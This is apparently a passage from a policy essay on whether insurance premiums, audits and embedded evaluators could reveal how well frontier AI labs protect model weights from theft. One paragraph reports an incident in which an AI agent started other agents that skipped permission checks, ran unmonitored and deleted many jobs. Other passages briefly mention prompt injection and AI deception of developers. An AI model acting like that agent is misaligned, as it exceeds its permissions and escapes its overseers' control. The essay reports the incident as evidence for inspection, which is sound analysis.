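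In June 2025, RAND proposed a federal repository of incident data (Livesay, 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*). In May 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged the Treasury to create a reinsurance backstop (Gallagher, 2026, *Is the Cyber Insurance Market Broken?*). Such a backstop could cover much of the damage from a stolen model if it were based on the size of the loss, regardless of the attacker's motive. However, it would pay the victims' insurers and give the lab no additional reason to protect its weights.

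### A state indemnity with fees set by experts

In 2024, Trout proposed that any developer training a model above a set amount of computing power should have to buy an indemnity directly from the government, which would pay for disasters that private insurers could not cover. The developer would pay a fee for each training run based on the estimated risk. Trout wants to avoid the mistake of the American nuclear scheme, which based fees on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely.

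To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey independent experts and the developers themselves. It would pay them according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share predicted to give it)

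Suppose 30% of the experts say that a lab's yearly chance of theft is above 5%, when the group had predicted that only 15% would. Their score is ln(30/15), or about 0.69. The other 70%, against a prediction of 85%, score ln(70/85), or about −0.19. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so honest answers should score higher if most of the other experts are honest too.

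Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a lab's own estimate when setting its fee, making sure most respondents are independent, fining collusion and rewarding whistleblowers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

The method can score answers even if nobody ever learns the truth, which suits it to secret theft. But it can only gather knowledge that someone has, and independent experts know little about a particular lab's defences. Charging for each training run is also a poor fit for theft, because a thief can steal a model years after it was trained. A yearly fee for as long as the lab kept the weights would fit better and would give the lab a reason to delete old models.

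If the survey did work, it could correct much of the weakness in labs' incentives. Suppose the lab in the running example were liable for every theft that harmed outsiders, as Trout prefers, and the government paid everything above the first $300 million. A fair fee would be $98.5 million a year (0.5% × $19.7 billion). The $30 million security measure that the lab rejected under ordinary liability would lower this fee by $19.7 million and save the lab another $21.5 million directly. The total saving of $41.2 million exceeds the measure's cost, so the lab would now pay for it.

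If the survey put the risk at a tenth of its true level, the lab would pay less than $10 million, and taxpayers would be subsidising it by almost $90 million a year. Labs would have a strong incentive to lobby for such an underestimate. Trout responds to the charge of subsidy by arguing that taxpayers already carry the risk, because no government can credibly promise to abandon the victims of a disaster or let a vital industry fail. A fee collected in advance at least recovers part of the cost. He also wants the scheme to expire or to shift more of the risk to private companies over time.

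This answer is persuasive for harm to outsiders, but it doesn't justify covering the lab's own $2.15 billion loss, which is the lab's strongest reason to guard the model. It also doesn't extend to the worst cases, as Trout acknowledges, because a government couldn't pay for a catastrophe that threatened human survival either.

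## Have cyber insurers' prices and requirements tracked real security?

Cyber insurers have priced companies' security for more than twenty years, and their record is the closest thing to a test of whether insurance could make a frontier lab more careful. Their prices have followed a company's size much more closely than the quality of its defences. When ransomware losses surged around 2020, insurers began to turn away companies without basic protections, but they mostly did not verify what applicants said they had installed.

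### What insurers put into their formulas

American insurers in the admitted market must file their pricing formulas with state regulators, who make them public. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, examined 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dating from 2007 to 2017, and found 69 different formulas. Nineteen used flat rates, a few of them with rough hazard groups. The other 50 multiplied a base rate by factors such as the policy limit and the customer's industry, and 39 of these also used the customer's answers about security.

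In slides published by the US Federal Trade Commission, Romanosky and colleagues describe an insurer with a flat rate. It assumed that 0.20% of its customers would suffer a computer attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60 per customer. After adding its margin, it charged each customer $153, whatever their defences. The table shows how prices varied in other filings, which may come from several insurers.

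| What varies | Lowest rate or factor | Highest rate or factor | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's assets | $5,000 (up to $100 million) | $45,000 (up to $100 billion) | 9 |
| Policy limit | 1.000 ($1 million) | 8.925 ($25 million) | 8.9 |
| Industry | 0.85 (accounting, for example) | 1.20 (health care, for example) | 1.4 |
| Written security policy | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.5 |

To earn the discount in the last row, a customer had to say that it had a written security policy and reviewed it at least once a year. The discount did not depend on what the policy required. But the insurer multiplied several factors of this kind together. If five of them had this range, the customer with the worst answers would pay 7.6 times as much as the one with the best (1.5⁵), so security could have affected the price almost as much as size did.

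The questionnaires were a weak basis for such large differences. Romanosky and colleagues compared 34 of them. The median length was 26 questions, and the questions focused heavily on how much personal and payment data the customer held. Only one insurer asked how much the customer spent on security.

The base rates also rested on weak evidence. Some insurers told regulators that they had too little data for normal methods and had looked at competitors' rates instead. One borrowed its loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans, and another said it had had no claims in three years. If insurers copy each other, their prices can be similar even though they didn't assess the risk independently.

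### What the prices implied about losses

In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) inferred from filed prices what insurers seemed to believe about losses. For example, one insurer charged companies with revenue between $50 million and $100 million a base rate of $5,225 for a $1 million limit, and about $690 (13.2%) more for a $2 million limit. The insurer pays out of the second million only if a loss exceeds the first, so the extra charge implies a roughly 0.07% chance each year of a loss that large ($690 ÷ $1 million).

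Woods and colleagues applied this reasoning to 6,828 prices from 26 Californian filings, all for an invented retailer with revenue of $50 million. For each insurer they picked a family of probability distributions, f(x), and calculated the expected payout at every deductible D and limit L that the insurer offered:

expected payout = ∫ (x − D) f(x) dx, taken from D to D + L, plus L × P(loss > D + L)

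A computer then adjusted the distribution until these payouts matched the filed prices as closely as possible. The calculation tends to overstate losses because it treats the whole price as expected payout, including the part that covers expenses and profit.

The insurers' prices varied widely and showed almost no agreement about catastrophic losses. Base premiums for cyber liability ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, nearly an 18-fold difference, though the policies were not identical. The gamma distribution, which has a fairly thin tail, best fit 16 insurers' prices, while heavier-tailed distributions better fit the other ten. Averaging all 26 gave the retailer an expected loss of $428,000 a year, but one insurer's prices more than doubled that figure and accounted for 99.2% of the probability of a loss above $100 million.

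Cyber insurers' prices also contain little information about individual customers' defences. Some insurers charged large companies 100 times as much as small ones, while underwriters adjusted the price for security and other traits at their discretion, often by a factor of between 0.75 and 1.25. Charging by size is reasonable because bigger companies have more to lose, but a company that improved its security could not easily tell how much it would save.

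These filings are an imperfect guide to how an insurer would treat a frontier lab, because the lab would probably buy much of its cover in the surplus-lines market, where underwriters may ask harder questions.

### Do security measures predict claims?

The most detailed published evidence is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which matched companies' answers to a long security questionnaire with American claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each protection, the analysts divided the chance of a claim or incident among companies without it by the chance among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means companies without the protection were twice as likely to have a claim or incident.

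| Protection | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hardening": tools that enforce secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that controls administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Multi-factor login for remote access, administrators and sensitive data together | 1.44 | – |
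| Multi-factor login for administrators, considered alone | 0.85 | – |

If these ratios measured cause and effect, insurers' adjustments for security were too small. With a range of 0.75 to 1.25, the customer with the worst security pays 1.7 times as much as the one with the best, and several individual protections in the table have ratios larger than 1.7. Insurers' priorities only partly matched the results. The three protections that most insurers mentioned were multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides a password), controls on administrator rights, and software that watches computers for signs of intrusion. The last two ranked second and third in the results, far behind hardening.

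There are good reasons to doubt that the ratios measure cause and effect. Only 4% of companies lacked hardening, so the highest ratio depends on a small and probably unusual group. Marsh McLennan examined each protection separately, although companies that have one tend to have others. Fixing critical flaws quickly also appeared to matter less than quickly fixing flaws one grade below them, which is odd. The answers may partly measure how well a company is run. Marsh McLennan also has a commercial interest, because it sells insurance broking and security advice to the companies it studies.

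In a 2025 follow-up, Marsh McLennan found that companies that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident (Musselwhite, 2025, *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*). The same doubt applies here, because rehearsals could keep a small breach from becoming a large one or could just be something careful companies do.

Insurers can learn about customers without asking them anything. *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk*, a set of Marsh McLennan slides (Stransky, 2024), compares 17,937 organisations by whether their names or data had appeared in criminal markets on the dark web. The insurance loss rate was 8.69% for those that had appeared there and 3.61% for the rest. Large organisations are probably more likely both to appear there and to claim, so size may again explain some of this gap.

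An insurer setting a price may only need signs that predict who will claim, whether or not they cause the claims. But a company choosing security measures needs to know which ones would keep intruders out, and the published studies do not isolate that effect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies complains in its *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the US Treasury, that security measures with solid evidence behind them "remain few and far between". Independent researchers could produce better evidence only with claims data, which insurers and brokers mostly do not share.

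### The ransomware shock

Insurers failed to price in the rise of ransomware, the hardest test of their pricing. In the filings from 2008 to 2018 that Woods and colleagues studied, 14 insurers sold ransomware cover as an add-on, for an average of $843, compared with $7,211 for cyber liability. One insurer cut its liability prices sharply in 2018. Ransomware attacks became more frequent and severe from 2019, and claims jumped that year and in 2020.

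Insurers then raised prices quickly. When the increases peaked in late 2021, American companies renewing their cyber policies paid on average more than twice as much as a year before. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023), premiums outside the surplus-lines market reached $4.6 billion in 2021, more than double the 2019 figure, though some of that growth came from new customers.

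Insurers also changed their requirements, which is the best evidence that they can influence security. Marsh McLennan lists 12 protections that became minimum requirements, including multi-factor login, tested backups, staff training and software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. A company that lacked any of them was more likely to be refused cover, and some companies found cover nearly impossible to buy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor login an industry standard. According to FDD, security chiefs also told researchers that insurers' questions helped them get funding from their boards.

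It is hard to say how much safer this made anyone, because governments and software companies were pushing multi-factor login in the same years. Ransomware claims eased in 2022, but the war in Ukraine had also disrupted some of the gangs. Marsh McLennan found that multi-factor login helped only where companies used it throughout, which a yes-or-no question cannot establish.

In a lawsuit that year, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware. The company had stated that it used multi-factor login for administrators and remote access, but Travelers said this protected only its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the company without cover when it needed it. Travelers had discovered what the company's security was like only after the attack.

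### What competition did next

High prices attracted more capital, and prices fell. FDD reports that worldwide premiums grew by less than 4% in 2023. In 2024 American premiums fell 7% while the number of policies hardly changed, so the average premium per policy also fell by about 7%. Stransky's clients who renewed in July 2024 with the same limits paid an average of 5.8% less per million dollars of cover. Downward pressure on prices probably continued, since S&P still described ordinary cyber reinsurance as plentiful in July 2026.

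Insurers had raised prices so far in 2021 and 2022 that they could then cut them and still make money, so the lower prices don't prove that security improved. Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that the median yearly loss from a breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years, and that the costliest tenth of incidents in 2024 averaged more than $28 million.

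Insurers kept their list of requirements when they cut prices. In October 2024 Stransky was still presenting the same 12 protections as the key to getting insured, but competition seems to have weakened enforcement. FDD wrote in May 2026 that insurers still based underwriting on customers' own statements, and had not used the claims process to hold customers to those statements because they feared losing market share or losing in court. FDD wants a federal reinsurance programme, so it has a reason to stress the market's failings. CSIS says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify security.

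The cycle suggests that premiums are an unreliable guide to the risk of model theft. Insurers raised prices to reflect ransomware only after heavy losses, then lowered them because capital was plentiful. Their response to the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks will show whether they now adjust prices to new threats any faster.

### The case against insurers as regulators

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, reward customers for adopting them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that none of this happened, and that it won't happen with AI insurance either.

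Schwarcz and Wolff's explanation is mostly that insurers find it difficult and expensive to assess a customer's security. Companies hide incidents, attackers change their methods, and a thorough technical inspection is expensive. An insurer can stay solvent by charging according to revenue and industry, so in a growing market it has little reason to pay for better information. Customers then learn that their premiums will be about the same whatever they do about security. For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require audits, tests and reports of harm. They note that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

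Lawyers make the shortage of information worse. In American litigation, a company can often keep confidential the material its lawyers commission to prepare for a lawsuit, so after a breach, companies have outside lawyers hire the investigators. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach, partly because the bank would have needed one for business reasons anyway.

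Lawyers have become very cautious as a result. Drawing on more than 60 interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing and strictly limited who saw the conclusions. Giving a report to an insurer could also forfeit its legal privilege, so the insurer may pay for an investigation without learning how the intruder got in.

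Insurers may not even want the details of a breach. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that plaintiffs might later obtain the information an insurer collects, which could increase its customers' liability. The insurer would often have to pay that liability, so information that would help it price future policies could also make a current claim more expensive. In the running example, an insurer could pay $125 million towards the response to a theft without ever seeing a full account of how the thief copied the weights.

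### The case for them

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the best-known case for the other side, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that an insurer does much of a regulator's work, because it has to judge which safety measures are worthwhile, and much of a court's, because it has to verify harm and decide who caused it. It can set deductibles, inspect customers, refuse careless ones and reject claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. Unlike a regulator, it also loses money when it gets these judgments wrong.

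Trout accepts that insurance sometimes makes policyholders less careful and asks when it makes them more careful. He compares insured companies with the same companies facing markets and lawsuits without insurance. Insurance helps by this measure if the insurer's loss prevention outweighs the moral hazard its policy creates. He expects the greatest benefit where companies would otherwise neglect a danger, for example because they could not pay for the harm, are racing competitors or have overconfident founders. He expects less benefit from insurance against small losses and defective products, since customers already punish companies for those.

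Trout and colleagues offer two encouraging precedents. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electricity, and it still tests electrical products. The Closed Claims Project pooled records of medical malpractice claims and used them to improve practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. In both cases, the insurers' knowledge became available to a whole industry.

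### Where they actually disagree

Part of the dispute comes from the choice of baseline. Schwarcz and Wolff measure cyber insurance against the hope that it would replace regulation, and by that standard it clearly failed. Trout asks whether companies are safer than they would have been without it. The spread of multi-factor login after 2020 might count as a success by his measure, even if many companies installed it badly.

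The cost of checking matters more. Romanosky and colleagues put average cyber premiums at $10,000 to $25,000. An insurer that spent $10,000 inspecting a customer who paid $20,000 would give up half its revenue from that customer, who might still leave for one of the roughly 500 other insurers offering cover. Trout agrees that such a market gives poor results, which is why he wants a single specialised insurer for a few large AI developers. The record of cyber insurance is strong evidence against leaving AI safety to ordinary competing insurers, but it isn't a test of his proposal, because under his proposal one premium could pay for a team of engineers.

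Cyber insurers' record is directly relevant to attackers who adapt, as ransomware gangs do and as an intelligence service that wanted a model's weights would. Trout lists changing risks among the factors that determine whether insurers succeed, and in this case that factor counts against his argument. Even a specialised insurer that inspected a lab every month could be checking for outdated methods of attack.

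Both camps see a role for government in improving the data. Schwarcz and Wolff think the data will probably improve only if regulators require it. Trout and colleagues want the government to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, and they suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. That would overcome lawyers' objections only if the law also kept such reports from plaintiffs. A lab would have another reason to resist, because an exact account of how someone reached its weights would help the next thief.

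## What could a premium reveal about how well a lab protects its weights?

The premium on an ordinary policy would reveal very little, because many policies exclude at least some theft by states, and states cause most of the expected harm in the running example. Insurers could write a contract with a more informative price, but they would need to inspect the lab's defences to set it, and outsiders would probably learn more from the inspectors' findings than from the price.

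The idea is still attractive, because a lab can't describe its defences in public without helping thieves. An insurer could examine them in confidence and publish only the premium. To be useful, the premium would have to change when the lab became better or worse at stopping the most dangerous thieves. Outsiders would also need to be able to see it and compare it with other labs' premiums.

### Premiums that ignore the main thief

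A premium reflects only the losses the insurer expects to pay. The table shows how the expected harm and the premiums in the running example would change if the lab improved its defences. The last column adds the same charges for capital and expenses as before.

| Change in the lab's defences | Expected harm to outsiders, per year | Pure premium, state theft excluded | Pure premium, state theft covered | Full premium, state theft covered |
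|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $1.3 million | $6.5 million | $20.6 million |
| State theft halved, from 4% to 2% | $60 million | $1.3 million | $3.9 million | $17.4 million |
| Criminal theft halved, from 1% to 0.5% | $90 million | $0.65 million | $5.9 million | $19.8 million |
| Both halved | $50 million | $0.65 million | $3.3 million | $16.6 million |

If the policy excludes theft by states, the lab could prevent $40 million of harm a year without lowering its pure premium, but could halve that premium by preventing only $10 million of harm.

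Such a premium could even rank two labs in the wrong order. Suppose Lab A has a 1% yearly chance of theft by criminals and a 2% chance of theft by a state. Lab B keeps criminals out better, so its chance of criminal theft is 0.5%, but intelligence services want its model more and have a 6% chance of getting it. Lab B's pure premium would be half of Lab A's, but its expected harm would be $130 million a year, compared with $60 million for Lab A.

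If the policy covers theft by states, the pure premium and the expected harm are each a fixed sum multiplied by the chance of any theft, so they rise and fall in exact proportion. The premium therefore tracks the chance of theft even when the policy limit is low, but with a low limit it doesn't reflect how dangerous a stolen model would be.

The full premium is a less sensitive measure of the lab's security. When the lab halves the risk of state theft, expected harm falls by 40% but the full premium falls by only 16%, because the insurer needs as much capital as before.

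### When would a policy that excludes states still help?

A criminals-only premium would be a good guide if the same defences stopped both kinds of thief equally well. Some defences work against both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten security controls for its model weights. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive parts of the network, which makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice, whoever the thief is. Another requires a second employee to approve access to the weights.

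A partial overlap would be enough. If halving criminal theft also cut state theft by a quarter, expected harm would fall from $100 million to $70 million. The premium would also fall, but by a larger percentage, so it would overstate the improvement.

However, Anthropic designed these controls to stop most non-state attackers. They aren't meant to stop insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or state programmes that specifically target the company. A spy on the staff would already have an approved laptop and a hardware security key. Two labs with the same ten controls could differ greatly in how well they vet and watch their employees, and the premium for a policy that covers only attacks by criminals might hardly reflect the difference.

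The premium would also partly reflect how well the lab protects against state theft if the insurer couldn't always enforce a state exclusion. If the insurer could prove a state's involvement in only half of state thefts, the pure premium would be $3.9 million, and it would fall to $2.6 million if the lab halved its risk of state theft. But a lab with poor logs would cost the insurer more, because the insurer would have less proof that a state was responsible.

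Better monitoring raises the insurer's costs because it uncovers more thefts. Suppose a lab goes from noticing one theft in ten to noticing half, and thefts come to light in no other way. The pure premium for a policy covering theft by states would rise from about $0.65 million to $3.3 million, even though the lab's weights would be no easier to steal.

### Other things that move the price

Cyber premiums more than doubled in a year after the ransomware losses, an increase large enough to hide a 16% discount for better defences. Comparing the premiums of labs that renew on the same day would avoid much of this problem.

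Differences in policy wording would be harder to allow for. The lab in the running example would pay $14.1 million for a policy that excluded all state theft and $20.6 million for one that covered it. That 46% difference is unrelated to the lab's defences and much larger than the saving from halving the risk of state theft. Large companies also negotiate their retentions and limits, and often buy several kinds of cover together. If the theft cover were part of a package priced at $100 million (an invented figure) that also covered copyright lawsuits and harmful chatbot answers, halving the risk of state theft would cut the total price by about 3%.

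With so few labs, each price would also depend heavily on one underwriter's judgment and one broker's bargaining. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers underpricing risk to win market share, and an insurer might well do that for a client as famous as OpenAI. A lab that disliked its price could decide not to buy insurance. It would also be hard to check whether the insurers had ranked the labs correctly, because at the running example's rates, five labs together would suffer one theft every four years on average and might not notice it.

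Outsiders rarely see what labs pay for insurance. A lab would have a security reason to object to publishing its premium, since thieves could take an unusually high one as a sign of weak security and target that lab first.

### Pricing what the insurer cannot see

A premium can reflect only what the insurer knows. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warned in June 2026 that insurers may soon know less about the most capable models. It was responding to Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Ed Pocock, who introduced the analysis, asked what happens to reinsurance when developers keep such models from the people the industry relies on to evaluate them.

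According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gallagher Re also thinks the usual tests are of little use to underwriters. Many models now score near the maximum, and developers increasingly train models on the test material. The tests measure how well a model performs rather than how it behaves, and they don't show whether failures would affect many policyholders at once. If independent evaluators can't examine restricted models, Gallagher Re expects insurers to price uncertainty instead of risk, which "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both".

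The warning is about how models behave, but it also matters for theft. An insurer that couldn't test a restricted model would have to guess how much damage a thief could do with it. It might then charge more to a lab that had kept a dangerous model from the public than to one that had released a similar model. The premium would partly reflect the lab's secrecy, which can result from taking security seriously.

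Gallagher Re gives a reason to think that restricting access to a model only briefly delays wider access to similar capabilities. The AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on the same hacking tests.

### Are refusals, limits and required controls more informative?

An insurer's refusal to cover a lab would be evidence about that lab's security if the insurer covered another lab on the same terms. If it refused every lab, it might lack the capital or not want to insure AI. Similarly, an insurer that adds the LMA 5564A exclusion to all its cyber policies has made a decision about state-backed attacks in general, without assessing any particular lab.

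The limit an insurer offers shows how much it is willing to lose, which depends on its capital and reinsurance as well as on the lab. Comparing the limits that one insurer offered two labs in the same month, say $300 million and $50 million, would be more useful. Even then, the insurer might have offered the second lab less because it already had more exposure to that lab through other policies.

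Required controls are probably the most useful of these signals. If an insurer refuses to renew a policy until the lab requires two people to approve every request for the weights, outsiders learn about a safeguard against both criminals and spies, and they can understand it without knowing anything about the insurance market. But a requirement is weak evidence unless someone checks that the lab has met it, and cyber insurers have mostly relied on what customers told them.

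Insurance has influenced safety before through published ratings, which car buyers can read without seeing an insurer's price. Trout and colleagues want similar ratings for AI agents, modelled on a schedule that the American insurance industry uses to grade communities' fire protection. A grade for weight security could stay the same while the market price of insurance changed.

### A contract that outsiders could compare

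Insurers could remove many of the distortions by offering every lab the same contract. The terms below would do most of the work.

| Term | Standard setting | Problem it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Response costs and liability after weight theft, nothing else | Bundled cover |
| Retention and limit | $25 million and $300 million for every lab | Negotiated terms |
| Prices quoted | One for theft by criminals, one for theft by anyone | Exclusion of states |
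| Thefts covered | Those that happen during the year and come to light within ten years | Old thefts and slow discovery |
| Renewal date | The same day for every lab | Market cycles |
| Inspection | The same tests at every lab, by people the insurer chooses | The insurer's ignorance |
| Publication | Both prices, any refusal and any special condition | Confidential prices |

The gap between the two prices would be the most useful number. In the running example it is $6.5 million, and it would fall to about $3.3 million if the lab halved its risk of state theft. Both prices include the charge for capital, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The part of the pure premium that covers state theft would be $2.6 million for Lab A and $7.8 million for Lab B, so outsiders could see that Lab B was more exposed to spies.

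In practice, the gap would also include a charge for uncertainty. Inspection is more likely to show which of two labs is better defended than to establish the chance of theft at either, so outsiders should treat the prices as a ranking. It would help if several insurers quoted before seeing each other's figures, because widely differing quotes would show how little they knew.

A ten-year discovery period would also raise the premium, because the insurer would have to hold capital against each policy for much longer. A shorter period would lower the premium but leave out more of the thefts that nobody notices at first.

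Labs would have little reason to buy this contract voluntarily, especially those that expected a bad price. A law like the one Trout proposes could require them to buy it. Publishing the prices a year late would make them less useful to thieves, but also to everyone else.

### What could an insurer inspect?

The most natural scale for a lab's security comes from the 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which defines five levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop at each.

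| Level | Attackers a lab at this level could probably stop | Approximate budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

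The premium for a policy that covers only theft by criminals stops being informative at about SL3. A lab that moved from SL3 to SL5 would be far more secure, but mostly against states, whose thefts the policy doesn't cover.

The scale also shows that realistic tests would be hard to pay for. The $20.6 million premium in the running example includes about $4.1 million for all the insurer's expenses, while one simulated SL4 attack could cost $10 million. The expense allowances in five such premiums would pay for about two attacks a year and leave nothing for the insurer's staff or claims handling. AI models should make the network part of the testing far cheaper, but they can't easily imitate a spy among the lab's employees.

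Anthropic's disclosures suggest what an inspector would find at a frontier lab. Judging by the attackers it names, the company's protection is closest to SL3, although SL3 is also supposed to stop many insiders whom Anthropic excludes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that reads the company's second risk report from a security specialist's point of view, found the same number of controls, with caveats on six of them blacked out. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws.

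The company also expects the problem to get harder. New data centres with uneven security give attackers more targets, and attackers' abilities may grow faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as the company makes distillation and misuse of its service more difficult. Mowshowitz, a detailed critic of the lab's safety plans, objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its weights still have only this level of protection even though it now has a more capable model for internal use only.

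An inspector would be most useful where a control exists but has gaps. The August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and none of them were monitored. Staff found out only because one deleted a large number of jobs. If a questionnaire had asked whether the company monitored its AI agents, the company could have truthfully answered "yes". In February and March, by contrast, an outside specialist spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

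An insurer could also tie the premium to security improvements a lab has promised. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and to complete most of a long list of security upgrades by July 2027. It shares the full plan with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. An insurer with inspection rights could ask to see the plan too, then lower the premium each time the company met a target.

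### Why AIUC-1 is not enough

AIUC launched an AI insurance standard, AIUC-1, in 2025, but it is for companies that sell AI agents and addresses a different risk from weight theft. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that agents which pass could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do.

The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical tests, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Lenny Zeltser, a security executive. The standard covers risks such as unauthorised actions by an agent and "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the seller's policies, processes and operational controls. A lab could get a certificate for one of its agents without showing anyone how it stores its weights.

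Zeltser's criticisms apply to any inspection that an insurer might set up for labs. The company selling an agent chooses which agent to certify and who audits it, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That answer is fair when claims are frequent, but much weaker for weight theft, because an insurer could certify a badly defended lab for years without paying a claim.

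### Auditors and evaluators inside the labs

By late 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

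These auditors may not examine defences against thieves. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, their job is to monitor model safety, and the internal controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The work would partly overlap, because a lab that restricts what its own models can reach also limits an intruder who takes control of one. An insurer would still need someone to test staff vetting, data centre security and access to the weights.

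Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as employees, could do more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to work this way and would publish their risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all its safety information public, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Someone might give the same reason for using a premium as a signal.

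People disagree about how far to trust those conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is understaffed, has close social ties to the labs, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. An insurer would have one advantage, because it could raise the price or refuse cover without the lab's consent. That threat would have little effect on a lab that could afford to go without insurance, unless the law required the lab to buy it.

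Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo had in mind the danger it studies, AI models deceiving their developers, but the method would suit weight security well. A lab could claim that no single employee can copy its leading model, and the evaluators could try to find one who can. If every lab had to make the same claims, the results would be easier to compare than the safety policies labs write for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies.

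### Audits, bond spreads and expert surveys

An audit could report a lab's security level directly, which would be easier to understand than a premium. A premium adds the insurer's estimate of how likely a theft is, and the insurer loses money if that estimate is too low. In principle, this makes the insurer more careful than an auditor who earns the same fee whatever happens. But this incentive depends on thefts being discovered, and it is weakest for covert theft by a state. For that risk, the insurer's estimate is worth little more than an auditor's opinion, and the premium also includes a charge for the insurer's capital.

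A catastrophe bond for a single lab would have a price that investors could update every day. But its spread, the return investors earn for bearing the risk, would be hard to interpret. In the running example, the yearly chance of a theft that harms outsiders is 0.5%, and it falls to 0.3% if the lab halves state theft. Investors in different layers of Beazley's 2025 bond received between 5.1 and 8.5 times their expected loss. If the lab's bond paid out in full after any such theft, a 0.5% chance at 5.1 times and a 0.3% chance at 8.5 times would both give a spread of 2.55%. The lab could therefore cut the expected harm by 40% without changing its spread. Investors could not use the spread on a bond shared by all the labs to tell them apart.

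A lab's ordinary debt would be a worse guide, because lenders care only whether the company can repay them. A lab with $131 billion on hand might still be able to repay its debts after losing $2.15 billion to a theft, and lenders could largely ignore harm that no court would hold the lab liable for.

Expert surveys can account for thefts that are never discovered, but most independent experts have never seen a lab's defences. Embedded evaluators and auditors have, or soon will, so a better survey would ask them for each lab's yearly chance of theft by criminals and by states. They could publish those two percentages without describing any of the lab's controls. A lab might still object to a high estimate, but it could hardly claim that publishing it helped thieves get past a specific control.

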